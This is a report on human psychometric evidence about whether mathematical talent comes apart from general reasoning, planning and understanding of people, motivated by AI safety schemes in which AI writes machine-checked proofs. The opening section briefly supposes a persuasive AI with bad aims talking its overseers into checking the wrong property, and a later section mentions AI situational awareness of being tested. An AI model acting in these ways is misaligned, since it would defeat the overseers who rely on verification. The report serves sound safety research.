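# Human evidence on whether mathematical talent comes apart from general and practical intelligence

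## The question and the terms needed to follow the evidence

Mathematical talent is the capacity to learn, use or create mathematics unusually well. For more than a century, psychologists have asked how it relates to other abilities, such as general reasoning, understanding of other people and practical sense. People who do well in mathematics tend to do well on other mental tests. Yet some people with a low IQ calculate brilliantly, and some great mathematicians have been poor at understanding other people.

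Whether mathematical skill comes with planning and persuasive ability matters for AI safety. Several proposals would have AI systems write mathematical proofs that software or machinery is safe, and have a separate program check those proofs. This arrangement is easier to trust if the system that writes the proofs need not also be a capable planner or persuader. A persuasive system with bad aims could, for instance, talk its overseers into checking the wrong property. This report starts with humans because psychologists have measured most of these abilities in people for decades, though the findings may not apply to machines.

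### Proofs as a safety measure

David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the idea a general form with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, and a safety specification, also mathematical, describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For an AI controller running a power grid, the world model would describe how voltages respond when the controller throws a switch, the specification might cap the probability of a blackout, and the proof would have to show that the controller stays under the cap in every situation the model allows. If the model leaves out ice storms, an ice storm can still cause a blackout even though the proof is valid.

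The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) defines formal verification as proving theorems or programs correct in formal languages that computers can check. The checking program can be tiny. One checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, has about 350 lines of code and checks about 40,000 theorems in seconds. Users have to trust the checker, but not the person or program that wrote the proofs.

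Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a research programme at the British public funding agency ARIA, extends this to systems too complex for ordinary proof. Its main example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path a system can take, much as a pendulum's energy falls through friction. If such a function exists, the system settles down. Finding one may be very hard, but testing a candidate is far easier, so AI does the search and a small trusted program does the test.

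That leaves the specification and the assumptions, where Ammann expects human auditors to concentrate. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* argues that a proof shows only that the program meets the specification, not that the specification fits the world. Writing specifications can't simply be left to a machine either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation from plain language into formal specifications mostly gets the form right but often gets the meaning wrong. ARIA originally wanted a more ambitious "gatekeeper" AI that would fully understand what another AI agent's actions would lead to in the real world. Skill at proof alone would not qualify a system for that job. A narrow proof writer could therefore be one component of the scheme, but other components would need wider knowledge.

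ARIA has also stopped paying for a dedicated effort to build a narrow proof writer. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a competition for a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected general-purpose models to gain many of the needed skills anyway. The £18 million went to tools instead. The human evidence bears only on whether a narrow proof writer is possible, not on whether anyone wants to fund one.

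### The statistical terms

A **correlation** is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. Among the schoolchildren in Charles Spearman's 1904 study, mathematics correlated 0.67 with French and 0.45 with the ability to tell musical pitches apart. The **standard deviation** is the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, and about 2 percent of people score higher.

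A correlation of 0.67 between mathematics and French still implies that a few mathematically gifted children will be poor at French. If scores follow the usual bell curve, children two standard deviations above average in mathematics will average 1.34 standard deviations above the mean in French (0.67 times 2). Their French scores will vary around that figure, and about one in 28 of these children will be below average. For pitch, the share is about one in six.

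**Factor analysis** looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that could have produced a table of correlations. Spearman had six measures and thought one factor was almost enough to explain their correlations. Each measure has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The loadings were 0.75 for mathematics, 0.88 for French and 0.67 for pitch. If two measures share nothing except the factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. That product is 0.66 for mathematics and French, almost exactly what Spearman observed, and 0.50 for mathematics and pitch, slightly higher than he observed. Later psychologists with more data found many pairs of tests that correlate more strongly than one factor can explain, so they added more factors.

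The surviving finding is the positive manifold: scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively with one another. The **general factor**, or *g*, is the single statistical factor that captures what those scores have in common. Someone who scores above average on vocabulary, pattern puzzles and arithmetic will have a high estimated *g*. In Spearman's data, *g* accounts for 56 percent of the variation in mathematics (0.75 squared), which leaves 44 percent for narrower talents, teaching and measurement error. Psychologists still dispute why the tests correlate. *g* describes differences between people, so it makes sense to rank one person above another on it, but not to say that a person's mind contains a certain amount of *g*.

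**Range restriction** is the shrinking of a correlation when a study includes only a narrow band of people. If *r* is the correlation in the whole population and *u* is the spread of scores in the chosen group divided by the spread in the population, the correlation inside the group is roughly

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

Suppose a researcher tests only children who score more than two standard deviations above average in mathematics. Their mathematics scores spread about a third as widely as those of all children, and this narrower range alone lowers the correlation between mathematics and French from 0.67 to about 0.29. A weak correlation in a study of professional mathematicians is therefore roughly what one should expect, even if the abilities are strongly correlated in the population.

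### Usually together or necessarily together

People often confuse the claim that two abilities usually go together with the claim that one cannot exist without the other. Correlations are evidence about the first claim but provide very little evidence about the second. Tall people are usually heavier than short people, for example, but some tall people are thin. One ability can also depend on another even when differences in the two are barely correlated. Nobody writes a novel without being able to read, yet reading speed may predict almost nothing about which adults write novels.

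The evidence for or against necessity comes mainly from **dissociations**, cases in which one ability is intact or outstanding while another is poor. For example, D.F., a patient with brain damage, could not judge the angle of a slot but could post a card through it. A single sound case of strong mathematics with poor planning or poor social understanding would be enough to refute the claim that mathematical talent requires the weaker ability. The reverse case, such as a shrewd negotiator who cannot do fractions, is irrelevant to that claim.

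A double dissociation has cases in both directions. For example, some patients understand speech but can hardly produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little. Such pairs allow a stronger inference than a dissociation in one direction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023) gives a short proof, due to Schmidt and Biafora. Suppose a single process *p* drives two measures, and neither measure ever falls when *p* rises. If the first measure is clearly higher in condition two than in condition one, *p* must have risen. If the second measure is clearly lower in condition two, *p* must have fallen. When both results occur, the single-process theory is false, because *p* cannot have both risen and fallen.

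The proof concerns experimental conditions, and applying it to two different people requires the further assumption that *p* affects scores in the same way in both. Even then, it rules out only the theory that one process accounts for all performance. It does not rule out a general factor alongside several narrower abilities, and hardly any psychologist now defends a general factor without them.

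Many researchers have also wanted dissociations to prove that the mind has separate parts. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* (2020) reports the counter-argument that dissociations are neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that two mental processes are distinct. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites work in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks with no separate modules. These are good objections to inferring the mind's structure from dissociations. They matter less here, because the question is whether a person can have one ability while lacking another, regardless of where in the brain either is located.

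The age at which an impairment began also matters. If an adult who learned mathematics normally loses social understanding through an injury but can still do mathematics, the case shows that mathematical ability can survive that loss, but leaves open whether a child who never had social understanding could have learned mathematics. *Developmental Dyscalculia in Relation to Individual Differences in Mathematical Abilities* (2024) stresses this difference between losing a skill and failing to acquire it, and *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* (2015) adds that abilities that are separate in adults may have become separate during development. Childhood cases are therefore more informative, though they need close inspection. Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, was for years a standard example of good language alongside impaired general cognition, but closer study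 found that children with the syndrome start talking much later than others and that their language develops along a different path.

Researchers can also look for necessity in large samples. In *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016) applied Necessary Condition Analysis to eight studies with 12,255 participants in all. This method checks for an empty corner in the scatter plot of scores. If creativity requires intelligence, there should be people with high intelligence and low creativity but none with low intelligence and high creativity. They report this pattern and conclude that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity. The result deserves some caution, since any positive correlation leaves fewer people in that corner, and a rare exception is easy to miss even among 12,000 people.

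Two abilities can be separable even if problems with them often occur together. *Developmental cognitive genetics* (2006) discusses twin studies of children whose language develops poorly for no obvious reason. Weak verbal short-term memory and weak grammar were both heritable but seemed to be influenced by different genes. A child can therefore have one problem without the other, though many have both.

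### Five kinds of mathematical skill

"Good at mathematics" covers at least five things, and researchers have studied them in different people.

| Skill | What the person does | Main human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Works out products, roots or calendar dates, often mentally | Savants, expert calculators, patients with brain injuries |
| School mathematics | Solves problems of types that teachers have taught | Test batteries, follow-ups of gifted children |
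| Contest problems | Finds an ingenious solution within hours, knowing that one exists | Contestants and gifted pupils |
| Research | Picks an open question and may work on it for years | Eminent and professional mathematicians |
| Formal proof | Writes a proof so that a computer program can check every step | Very little |

A savant is a person with one outstanding skill and much lower general ability or a developmental condition. Savants show the most dramatic dissociations, but mostly in calculation, the skill furthest from what the safety proposals require. Plain computation also has a lower loading on *g* than arithmetic problem solving does, so it should separate more easily from other abilities. Calculation itself involves several skills that can be lost separately. *Developmental Dyscalculia in Relation to Individual Differences in Mathematical Abilities* reports that patients who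 lose number skills through brain damage very often lose only some of them, in no fixed order. For example, a patient may have trouble with written digits but manage with number words.

The safety proposals need formal proof, which is the area with the least human evidence. The closest substitutes are probably contest and research mathematics, which involve finding an argument, and programming, which demands exactness. Results about mental multiplication or school marks are less direct evidence about ability in formal proof.

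### Matching AI capabilities to human measures

Planning has the closest human counterpart. Psychologists test it with puzzles such as the Tower of London, in which players rearrange coloured balls in as few moves as possible and so must think several moves ahead. Economists use strategic games, where the best move depends on what the other players will do. Both take minutes and have fixed rules, whereas an AI system planning a month-long project has to cope with surprises that neither test contains. Measures of practical intelligence, meaning skill at ill-defined everyday and work problems that are not taught in school, come a little closer to testing this.

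The available measures match persuasion less closely. The usual ones test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. In one, Reading the Mind in the Eyes (the Eyes Test), people look at a photograph of someone's eyes and choose the mental state it shows. Bargaining experiments come closer to persuasion because a player gains by judging what the other side will accept. But a person may read others well and still fail to change their minds, and a practised salesman may succeed by following a script.

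Situational awareness has no close human counterpart. An AI system has it if the system knows what it is, where it is running and whether someone is testing it, and uses that knowledge. Healthy adults know that they are human and roughly where they are, and people who sit an intelligence test know that it is a test. Doctors ask confused patients for their name, the place and the date, but nearly all healthy adults would answer correctly, so their scores would vary too little to correlate with other abilities. Dissociations are just as hard to find, because a mathematician who did not know what kind of thing he was, or could not tell an examination from ordinary work, would have a severe general illness and would be poor evidence that one ability can be missing on its own. Tests of self-knowledge, such as asking people to predict their own scores, do show differences between people, but they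 measure how well people judge their own skill, which is only a small part of situational awareness in an AI system.

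## Test scores: how mathematics goes with other reasoning

Psychologists have far more data on how mathematical ability correlates with other kinds of reasoning than with planning or persuasion. The data go back to a 1904 study by the English psychologist Charles Spearman, which measured the correlations between mathematics, French and pitch discrimination.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman wanted to know whether different kinds of cleverness had anything in common. At a village school, he got a ranking of the pupils by brightness in class. He also asked the two oldest children, separately, to rank the others for common sense outside school, and he tested how small a difference in tone, shade or weight each child could detect. At a preparatory school, he used the pupils' rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics, along with a pitch test and a ranking for musical talent.

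All the correlations at the preparatory school were positive. Mathematics correlated 0.70 with classics, 0.64 with English and 0.51 with musical talent. The pitch test correlated less strongly with musical talent (0.40) than mathematics did. These figures come from only the 22 pupils who took music lessons, so chance could have changed them a lot. For example, mathematics and pitch correlated 0.45, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.73. Psychologists accept the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between different mental tests, because much larger studies have kept finding it.

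Spearman also knew that measurement error lowers correlations, and he devised a correction that divides the observed correlation between two abilities by √(*ab*), where *a* is the correlation between repeated measurements of the first ability and *b* is the same for the second. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated only 0.52, but the man's rounds correlated 0.74 with each other and the woman's 0.36. The corrected correlation is 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), which is almost exactly 1, as it should be for two people aiming at the same things.

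At the village school, the rankings of intelligence correlated 0.38 on average with the sense tests, and the correction raised this to about 1 as well. Spearman concluded that the different kinds of intelligence have the same thing in common as the senses do. A few small groups were too little evidence for that conclusion. The three sense tests correlated only 0.25 with one another, and a figure of 0.35 would have lowered the corrected result to 0.87. Spearman himself found an exception, since two Latin exercises and two French ones still correlated only 0.86 after correction, so each language involved something specific to it.

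### How a general factor comes out of a table

Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of people and finds these (invented) correlations:

| | Mathematics | Pattern puzzles | Vocabulary | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Vocabulary | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

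If a single factor explains the table, each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor. Multiplying the correlations of mathematics with pattern puzzles and with vocabulary, then dividing by the correlation between pattern puzzles and vocabulary, gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The loadings of the other two tests cancel, so 0.64 is the square of the mathematics loading, and the loading itself is 0.8. Dividing the top row by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for pattern puzzles, 0.6 for vocabulary and 0.5 for digit memory.

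This calculation used four of the six correlations, so the other two can be used to check it. The correlation between pattern puzzles and digit memory should be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the correlation between vocabulary and digit memory should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Both match the table. Real tables never fit this neatly, so software searches for the loadings whose products come closest to all the correlations at once.

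A loading of 0.8 means that people one standard deviation above the mean on *g* score, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics. Squaring the four loadings gives the share of variation in each test that *g* accounts for: 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent. The average is about 44 percent, and in real test batteries it is usually between 40 and 50. Among people with exactly the same *g*, the four scores in this example would be unrelated, so the better mathematicians would have no better vocabulary than the others.

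If the psychologist adds a fifth test, in which people continue a series of numbers, and its loading is 0.7, it should correlate 0.56 with mathematics. If the correlation is 0.70 instead, the two tests share something beyond *g*, and the psychologist needs to add a second, narrower factor for work with numbers.

### Two places for mathematics in Carroll's hierarchy

The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed hundreds of such tables and in 1993 arranged the results in three layers, with *g* at the top, a few broad abilities in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists have since merged his scheme with one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, and the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model now has 17 broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones.

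The model includes mathematics in two places. Quantitative reasoning is a narrow ability within fluid reasoning, the broad ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. It covers number problems that need no advanced mathematics, such as continuing a series. Quantitative knowledge is a separate broad ability, consisting of the mathematics a person has learned. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) lists it beside verbal ability and visuospatial processing. A bright child who has missed years of school might be strong in quantitative reasoning and weak in quantitative knowledge.

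The broad abilities are substantially correlated. An earlier meta-analysis by Bryan and Mayer (2020) pooled 60 articles and put the average correlation among them between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the statistical model. If a person is two standard deviations above average in one broad ability, the chance that they are below average in a second one is about 1 in 9 with a correlation of 0.52, and about 1 in 25 with a correlation of 0.66.

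### Mathematics in the large syntheses

The most detailed figures for mathematics come from the manuals that publishers issue with their tests. Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, collected 47,231 correlations from the manuals of 122 test batteries. They left out clinical samples, and they sorted 1,060 separate tests by the ability each one measures. All the average correlations between cognitive abilities and mathematical skills were positive. A selection:

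| Ability | Quick number facts | Calculation | Mathematical knowledge | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Deduction | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Finding a rule from examples | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Vocabulary | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Working memory | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Picturing shapes | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

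Quantitative reasoning has the highest correlations, but many of its tests use numbers and require some arithmetic, so part of the correlation is between mathematics and itself. For this reason, Niileksela and colleagues removed the direct effect of quantitative reasoning from their follow-up model. More surprisingly, vocabulary correlates with problem solving at least as strongly as deduction does, and more strongly than the ability to picture shapes does. Quick recall of number facts correlates most weakly with nearly everything, which fits the earlier point that simple computation separates from other abilities more easily than problem solving does.

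Niileksela and colleagues then fitted a model in which *g* influences the broad abilities, which in turn influence mathematics. Fluid reasoning and learned verbal knowledge were the most consistent predictors. Once the model took the other abilities into account, visual processing contributed almost nothing to the more advanced skills. The correlations varied a good deal between samples, and chance could not explain about 85 percent of that variation. The data come only from English speakers in the United States and mix all ages together.

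Unal, Kartal and colleagues (2023), in *Relative Contributions of G and Basic Domain-Specific Mathematics Skills to Complex Mathematics*, analysed 448 research samples, with 431,344 people in total, to find out whether success in harder mathematics depends more on *g* or on mastery of the basics. Their *g* combined intelligence tests, short-term memory and executive functions, which people use to keep a goal in mind, resist distraction and switch between rules. It predicted speed with number facts, multi-step computation and word problems. Basic mathematical skills also contributed, but consistently less than *g*. The pattern was similar in younger and older people, and in people with and without learning disabilities. Unal and colleagues caution that their model may understate the contribution of basic skills.

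Correlations in children are somewhat lower. Amland, Grande and colleagues, in *Cognitive Factors Underlying Mathematical Skills* (2025), gathered 2,696 correlations for ages 4 to 16. When researchers tested mathematics and other abilities at the same time, language, spatial ability, working memory and nonverbal IQ mostly correlated with mathematics at between 0.25 and 0.50. When they tested mathematics later than the other abilities, most correlations were nearer 0.30.

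All of this evidence concerns school mathematics. The hardest calculation items in the Woodcock-Johnson, a widely used American test battery, reach calculus. No item requires an original proof, so the syntheses provide little evidence about research mathematics or formal proof.

### How much the general factor leaves unexplained

In the model by Niileksela and colleagues, the total effect of *g* was 0.42 on quick number facts, 0.52 on calculation, 0.59 on problem solving and 0.62 on mathematical knowledge. Squaring these effects gives the share of variation *g* explains, which is 17, 27, 35 and 38 percent, so well over half is unexplained in every case. Adding the other cognitive abilities and the more basic mathematical skills raises the explained share for problem solving to 67 percent.

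Other researchers give *g* a much larger share. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky, 2025) cites work in which *g* accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the variation in academic skills. Much of the gap is probably because the 2026 synthesis used single tests, which are short and noisy, while examinations and combined scores average out some of the noise. These findings suggest that *g* leaves 30 to 50 percent of the variation in well-measured school mathematics unexplained, and more of the variation in any single test.

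These percentages also let us estimate how many people of ordinary general ability are strong in mathematics. In the whole population, about one person in 44 scores at least two standard deviations above average in mathematics. Among people with exactly average *g*, assuming scores follow bell curves, about one in 430 will score that high if *g* explains 50 percent of the variation, and about one in 7,700 if it explains 70 percent. Even at the lower rate, a country of 60 million would have thousands of such people, because many millions of its people are close to average in *g*.

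### Four explanations of the correlations

**One underlying cause.** Spearman suspected that people differ in a kind of mental energy that powers all mental work. Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist who defended *g* for decades, proposed instead that people differ in the speed or efficiency of their neural processes. On either account, a child with more of the common resource does better at everything, and specific talents and training then raise or lower particular scores. Jensen could cite as evidence that very dissimilar tasks have nearly equal *g* loadings. If he was right, a person with little of the common resource could excel in mathematics only through an extraordinary specific talent, which would be unusual but possible.

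**Overlapping samples of small processes.** Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, showed that the same correlations could arise with no common cause. In a mind with 1,000 small, independent processes, a mathematics test might draw on a random 640 and a vocabulary test on a random 360. About 230 processes would then serve both tests by chance. If every process counts equally, the correlation is 230 / √(640 × 360), or 0.48, as in the invented table above. The same method reproduces the table's other entries, because a test's loading is the square root of the share of processes it draws on (√0.64 = 0.8). We therefore cannot decide between Thomson's and Spearman's explanations from correlations alone.

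On Thomson's account, a person's mathematical ability can differ from another of their abilities to the extent that the two draw on different processes. Here 410 of the 640 mathematical processes play no part in vocabulary. A person would rarely excel only at an activity that draws on most of the mind, so isolated talent should be more common in mental multiplication than in research mathematics. The theory has trouble explaining why repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, when the two look as if they should share most of their processes, and why vocabulary correlates strongly with pattern puzzles, which look quite different.

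**Abilities that help each other grow.** The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as a child develops. Better language helps a child follow a mathematics lesson, and mathematics gives practice in exact reasoning that helps elsewhere. In a simplified version with two abilities, suppose each child has independent limits for mathematics and language, and each ability ends up at its own limit plus 0.3 times the final level of the other. If the limits vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55.

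In this model, help from other abilities is useful to mathematics but not required. A child whose language never developed would lose that help but still reach the limit set for mathematics alone, which in a few children might be very high. Critics object that the tests with the highest *g* loadings also tend to be the most heritable, which is hard to explain if abilities start out unrelated. Niileksela and colleagues found that basic skills predict advanced ones, as the model would predict, but they note that a strong test would require following the same children over time.

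**Overlapping executive processes.** Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) resembles Thomson's, except that some processes matter far more than others. Each test requires processes specific to its subject, and nearly all tests also require executive functions, which can act as a bottleneck. Suppose a word problem requires a child to keep track of several conditions and to handle fractions. If the child keeps track of the conditions 50 percent of the time and handles the fractions correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance of a correct answer is about 48 percent. Perfect command of fractions would raise it only to 50 percent.

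Of the four theories, only this one comes close to implying that difficult mathematics requires other abilities. If it is right, nobody with very poor executive functions does difficult mathematics. Someone could still be good at mathematics but weak in an ability for reasons unrelated to executive functions, such as having a poor vocabulary from reading little. Strong mathematics with poor planning should be harder to find, because planning presumably depends on the same executive functions. But the theory requires only that these functions be adequate, which isn't enough to make someone a good planner in practice.

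Factor analysis cannot settle the dispute, since solutions with and without a general factor can fit the same correlations equally well. All the theories allow uneven profiles of ability, and none treats high general ability as strictly necessary for mathematics. They differ on how uneven a profile can become and which weaknesses would limit a person's mathematics.

### Are abilities less correlated among the very able?

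Spearman noticed in the 1920s that tests correlate less in able groups than in weak ones, and called this a law of diminishing returns. It attracted fresh attention in 1989, when Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel divided the samples used to standardise two Wechsler intelligence tests into five groups by ability. *Differences in Heritability Across Groups Differing in Ability* (Detterman, Thompson and Plomin, 1990) reports that the subtests correlated more than twice as strongly in the low-IQ groups as in the high-IQ groups, and that the difference remained after correction for range restriction. Detterman and colleagues then found broadly the same decline in 140 pairs of twins, except in the lowest group, which was small.

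If abilities are less strongly correlated among very able people, correlations from the general population would understate how often a strong mathematician is unremarkable at something else.

Correlations between abilities can be weaker among gifted pupils than among ordinary ones only because the gifted pupils were selected from a narrower range of scores, a problem called range restriction. A researcher might mistake this for an effect of giftedness. Comparing the top quarter of pupils with the bottom quarter is fairer, because range restriction alone would lower the correlations in both groups equally.

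Test ceilings are harder to deal with, because they affect only the top. If the ablest tenth of pupils answer all 40 questions on a mathematics test correctly, their scores are identical and cannot correlate with anything. A test with too few hard questions has a milder form of the same problem. Corrections for range restriction don't fix this, because the test didn't measure the missing differences. Correlations at the top also depend on how the scale is spaced, and nobody knows whether the step from IQ 130 to 140 is the same size as the step from 90 to 100.

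Later evidence suggests that cognitive abilities correlate more weakly in abler groups, but it does not settle the question. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, reviewed 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found support for the effect. But Facon (2004), in *Are correlations between cognitive abilities highest in low-IQ groups during childhood?*, found no significant difference in French children aged 4 to 9. He used each of seven subtests in turn to split the children into a low and a high group, then compared the two groups' correlations among the other six subtests.

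The best test so far for mathematics is *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*. The researchers divided the standardisation samples of two editions of the Woodcock-Johnson, with 4,470 and 3,891 pupils, into the lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter by ability. To limit range restriction, they formed the groups with one set of tests and measured the correlations with another. In the older edition, overall ability predicted mathematics better among the weaker pupils, but in the newer edition there was no difference between the groups. When they extracted *g* statistically from the broad abilities, however, it explained relatively more of low-ability pupils' mathematics scores, while the separate broad abilities explained relatively more for high-ability pupils.

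Results from younger children are less clear. *Taking a Closer Look*, a study of how preschool abilities predict school mathematics, found that general cognitive skills improved the prediction only for children in the middle of the ability range. Among children of high intellectual ability, only early number skills predicted later results. That would fit the expected weaker link between mathematics and general ability among the most able children, but it doesn't explain why general skills also added nothing in the low-ability group.

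Even a strong version of the law would not make able mathematicians poor at other reasoning. Someone three standard deviations above average in mathematics and one above average in vocabulary still has a better vocabulary than 84 percent of the population, though the gap between the two is very large and colleagues might well remark on it.

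## Test scores: how mathematics goes with understanding people and practical sense

Mathematics scores correlate at only about 0.2 with scores on tests of understanding people, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for most other kinds of reasoning. A brilliant mathematician who misreads colleagues is therefore much less surprising than one who reasons badly about everything else. It is hard to say how much less surprising, because many tests of understanding people are poor.

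### Abilities for people and abilities for things

The most useful figures come from a 2021 meta-analysis by Bryan and Mayer. They used 2,322 correlations from 87 studies, covering 24,627 people, to test whether the abilities used to reason about people form a separate group from those used to reason about things.

Bryan and Mayer counted three abilities as people-centred. Emotional intelligence is skill at recognising, understanding and managing emotions. In one test, a woman's irritating neighbour moves to another state, and test-takers choose her most likely feeling from a list that includes regret, relief and joy. Social intelligence covers knowledge of etiquette and judgement about social situations. Personal intelligence is the ability to understand personality, including one's own. They accepted only tests with right and wrong answers, so they left out questionnaires in which people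 rate their own social skill.

The thing-centred group consisted of spatial ability, quantitative knowledge and fluid reasoning, which most tests measure with abstract patterns. It included the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, as a measure of quantitative knowledge. The SAT's verbal section was in a mixed group with vocabulary, reading and long-term memory, because words describe both people and things.

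People-centred abilities correlated 0.43 with one another on average and 0.29 with thing-centred abilities. Thing-centred abilities correlated 0.74 with one another. Mixed abilities correlated 0.36 with people-centred abilities and 0.43 with thing-centred ones. All these correlations include Spearman's correction for measurement error. The tests used for the 0.29 figure had an average reliability (the correlation between a test and a repeat of itself) of 0.73, so the uncorrected scores probably correlated at about 0.21.

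Quantitative knowledge had some of the weakest links with the people-centred abilities:

| | Quantitative knowledge | Fluid reasoning | Vocabulary and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional intelligence | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Social intelligence | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Personal intelligence | 0.18 | – | 0.41 |

The 0.18 comes from only two correlations, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.54. The other two figures for quantitative knowledge are more certain because they come from 35 and 63 correlations.

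The abilities in the people-centred group are only loosely related. Social intelligence correlated only 0.23 with emotional intelligence, which is no more than either correlates with mathematics. Part of the problem is that tests of social intelligence had an average reliability of 0.63, and the lowest was 0.10. If a test with a reliability of 0.10 is paired with one of 0.80, Spearman's correction multiplies the observed correlation by 3.5, so a chance correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.35. The division between people and things is clearer for emotional and personal intelligence than for social intelligence, which grouped with reading and writing in a small exploratory factor analysis.

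### A 1-in-10,000 mathematician

To illustrate what a correlation of 0.29 would mean, we can take a hypothetical woman at the 1-in-10,000 level in mathematics, which is 3.72 standard deviations above average. We assume that both abilities follow normal distributions and that the correlation is as strong among the very able as among everyone else.

Her expected score on a people-centred ability is 0.29 × 3.72, or about 1.1 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 86 percent of the population. People with her mathematical ability vary around this figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.29²), or 0.96. The population average is 1.13 of these standard deviations below her expected score, so she has a 13 percent chance of being below average.

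If we use 0.74 instead, her expected score on another thing-centred ability is 2.75 standard deviations above average, with a spread of only 0.67 around it. The chance that she is below average on that ability is about 1 in 50,000.

A country of 60 million has about 6,000 people at or above her level in mathematics. If the correlation is 0.29, roughly 700 of them are worse than the average person at understanding people. Only about three, or one in 2,000, should be more than two standard deviations below average, compared with one in 44 in the general population. If many great mathematicians are that poor at understanding people, then either the normal distribution doesn't describe the extremes well or something other than talent draws such people into mathematics.

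The 13 percent could be too low or too high. It uses the average for all thing-centred abilities, and the figures for quantitative knowledge alone give a higher chance, 18 percent for emotional intelligence and 20 percent for social intelligence. But 58 of the 87 studies used university students, and universities select for mathematics, which narrows the range of scores and has probably lowered the correlations. If students' mathematics scores spread three quarters as widely as the general population's, a correlation of 0.29 among students corresponds to about 0.37 in the population, and the chance falls to 7 percent.

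### What the Eyes Test measures

Much of the research on understanding people relies on the Eyes Test, in which people choose one of four words, such as "playful" or "irritated", for each of 36 photographs. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues at Cambridge published the current version in 2001, and researchers have since used it in more than 1,500 studies. His group has given the test to a leading mathematician.

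People with higher IQs do slightly better on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. Crystal Baker and colleagues, in *Eyes and IQ* (2014), pooled 77 results and found an average correlation of 0.24. Nora Murphy and Judith Hall's 2011 meta-analysis covered a wider range of tasks in which people judge others from their faces, voices or behaviour, and found an average of 0.19. A later meta-analysis of 133 samples covered only recognising emotions and also found an average of 0.19, but school achievement scores such as the SAT showed no link with emotion recognition.

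Psychologists don't agree on what the Eyes Test measures, which makes these averages less meaningful. Its creators took the photographs from magazines, so nobody knows what the people in them were feeling. They chose the answers themselves and, according to The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, first checked them on only eight people. They then gave 40 candidate items to 225 people and kept an item if at least half chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong word. A "correct" answer is therefore roughly the one that most people in a British sample gave, so someone who read the eyes better than the majority would lose marks.

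In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) applied the same rules to large new samples. In each of the six samples detailed enough to check, two to four items failed because too many people chose the same wrong answer. They also describe a Chinese study in which more than 60 percent of people chose a "wrong" answer to one item and fewer than 30 percent chose the "right" one. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that when people describe the eyes in their own words, only about 40 percent of the descriptions match even the positive or negative tone of the official answer.

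The test's 36 items also may not measure a single ability. If they did, one factor should explain the correlations between them. In nine samples of between 558 and 9,267 people, Higgins and colleagues found only weak correlations between items, with a typical average of 0.12, and neither one factor nor any arrangement of several fit well. Estimated reliability ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, but these estimates are hard to interpret when the test may not measure one thing. Reliability varies even more across the whole literature. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a review in which it ranged from 0.17 to 0.96, with 58 percent of estimates below 0.70, the usual minimum.

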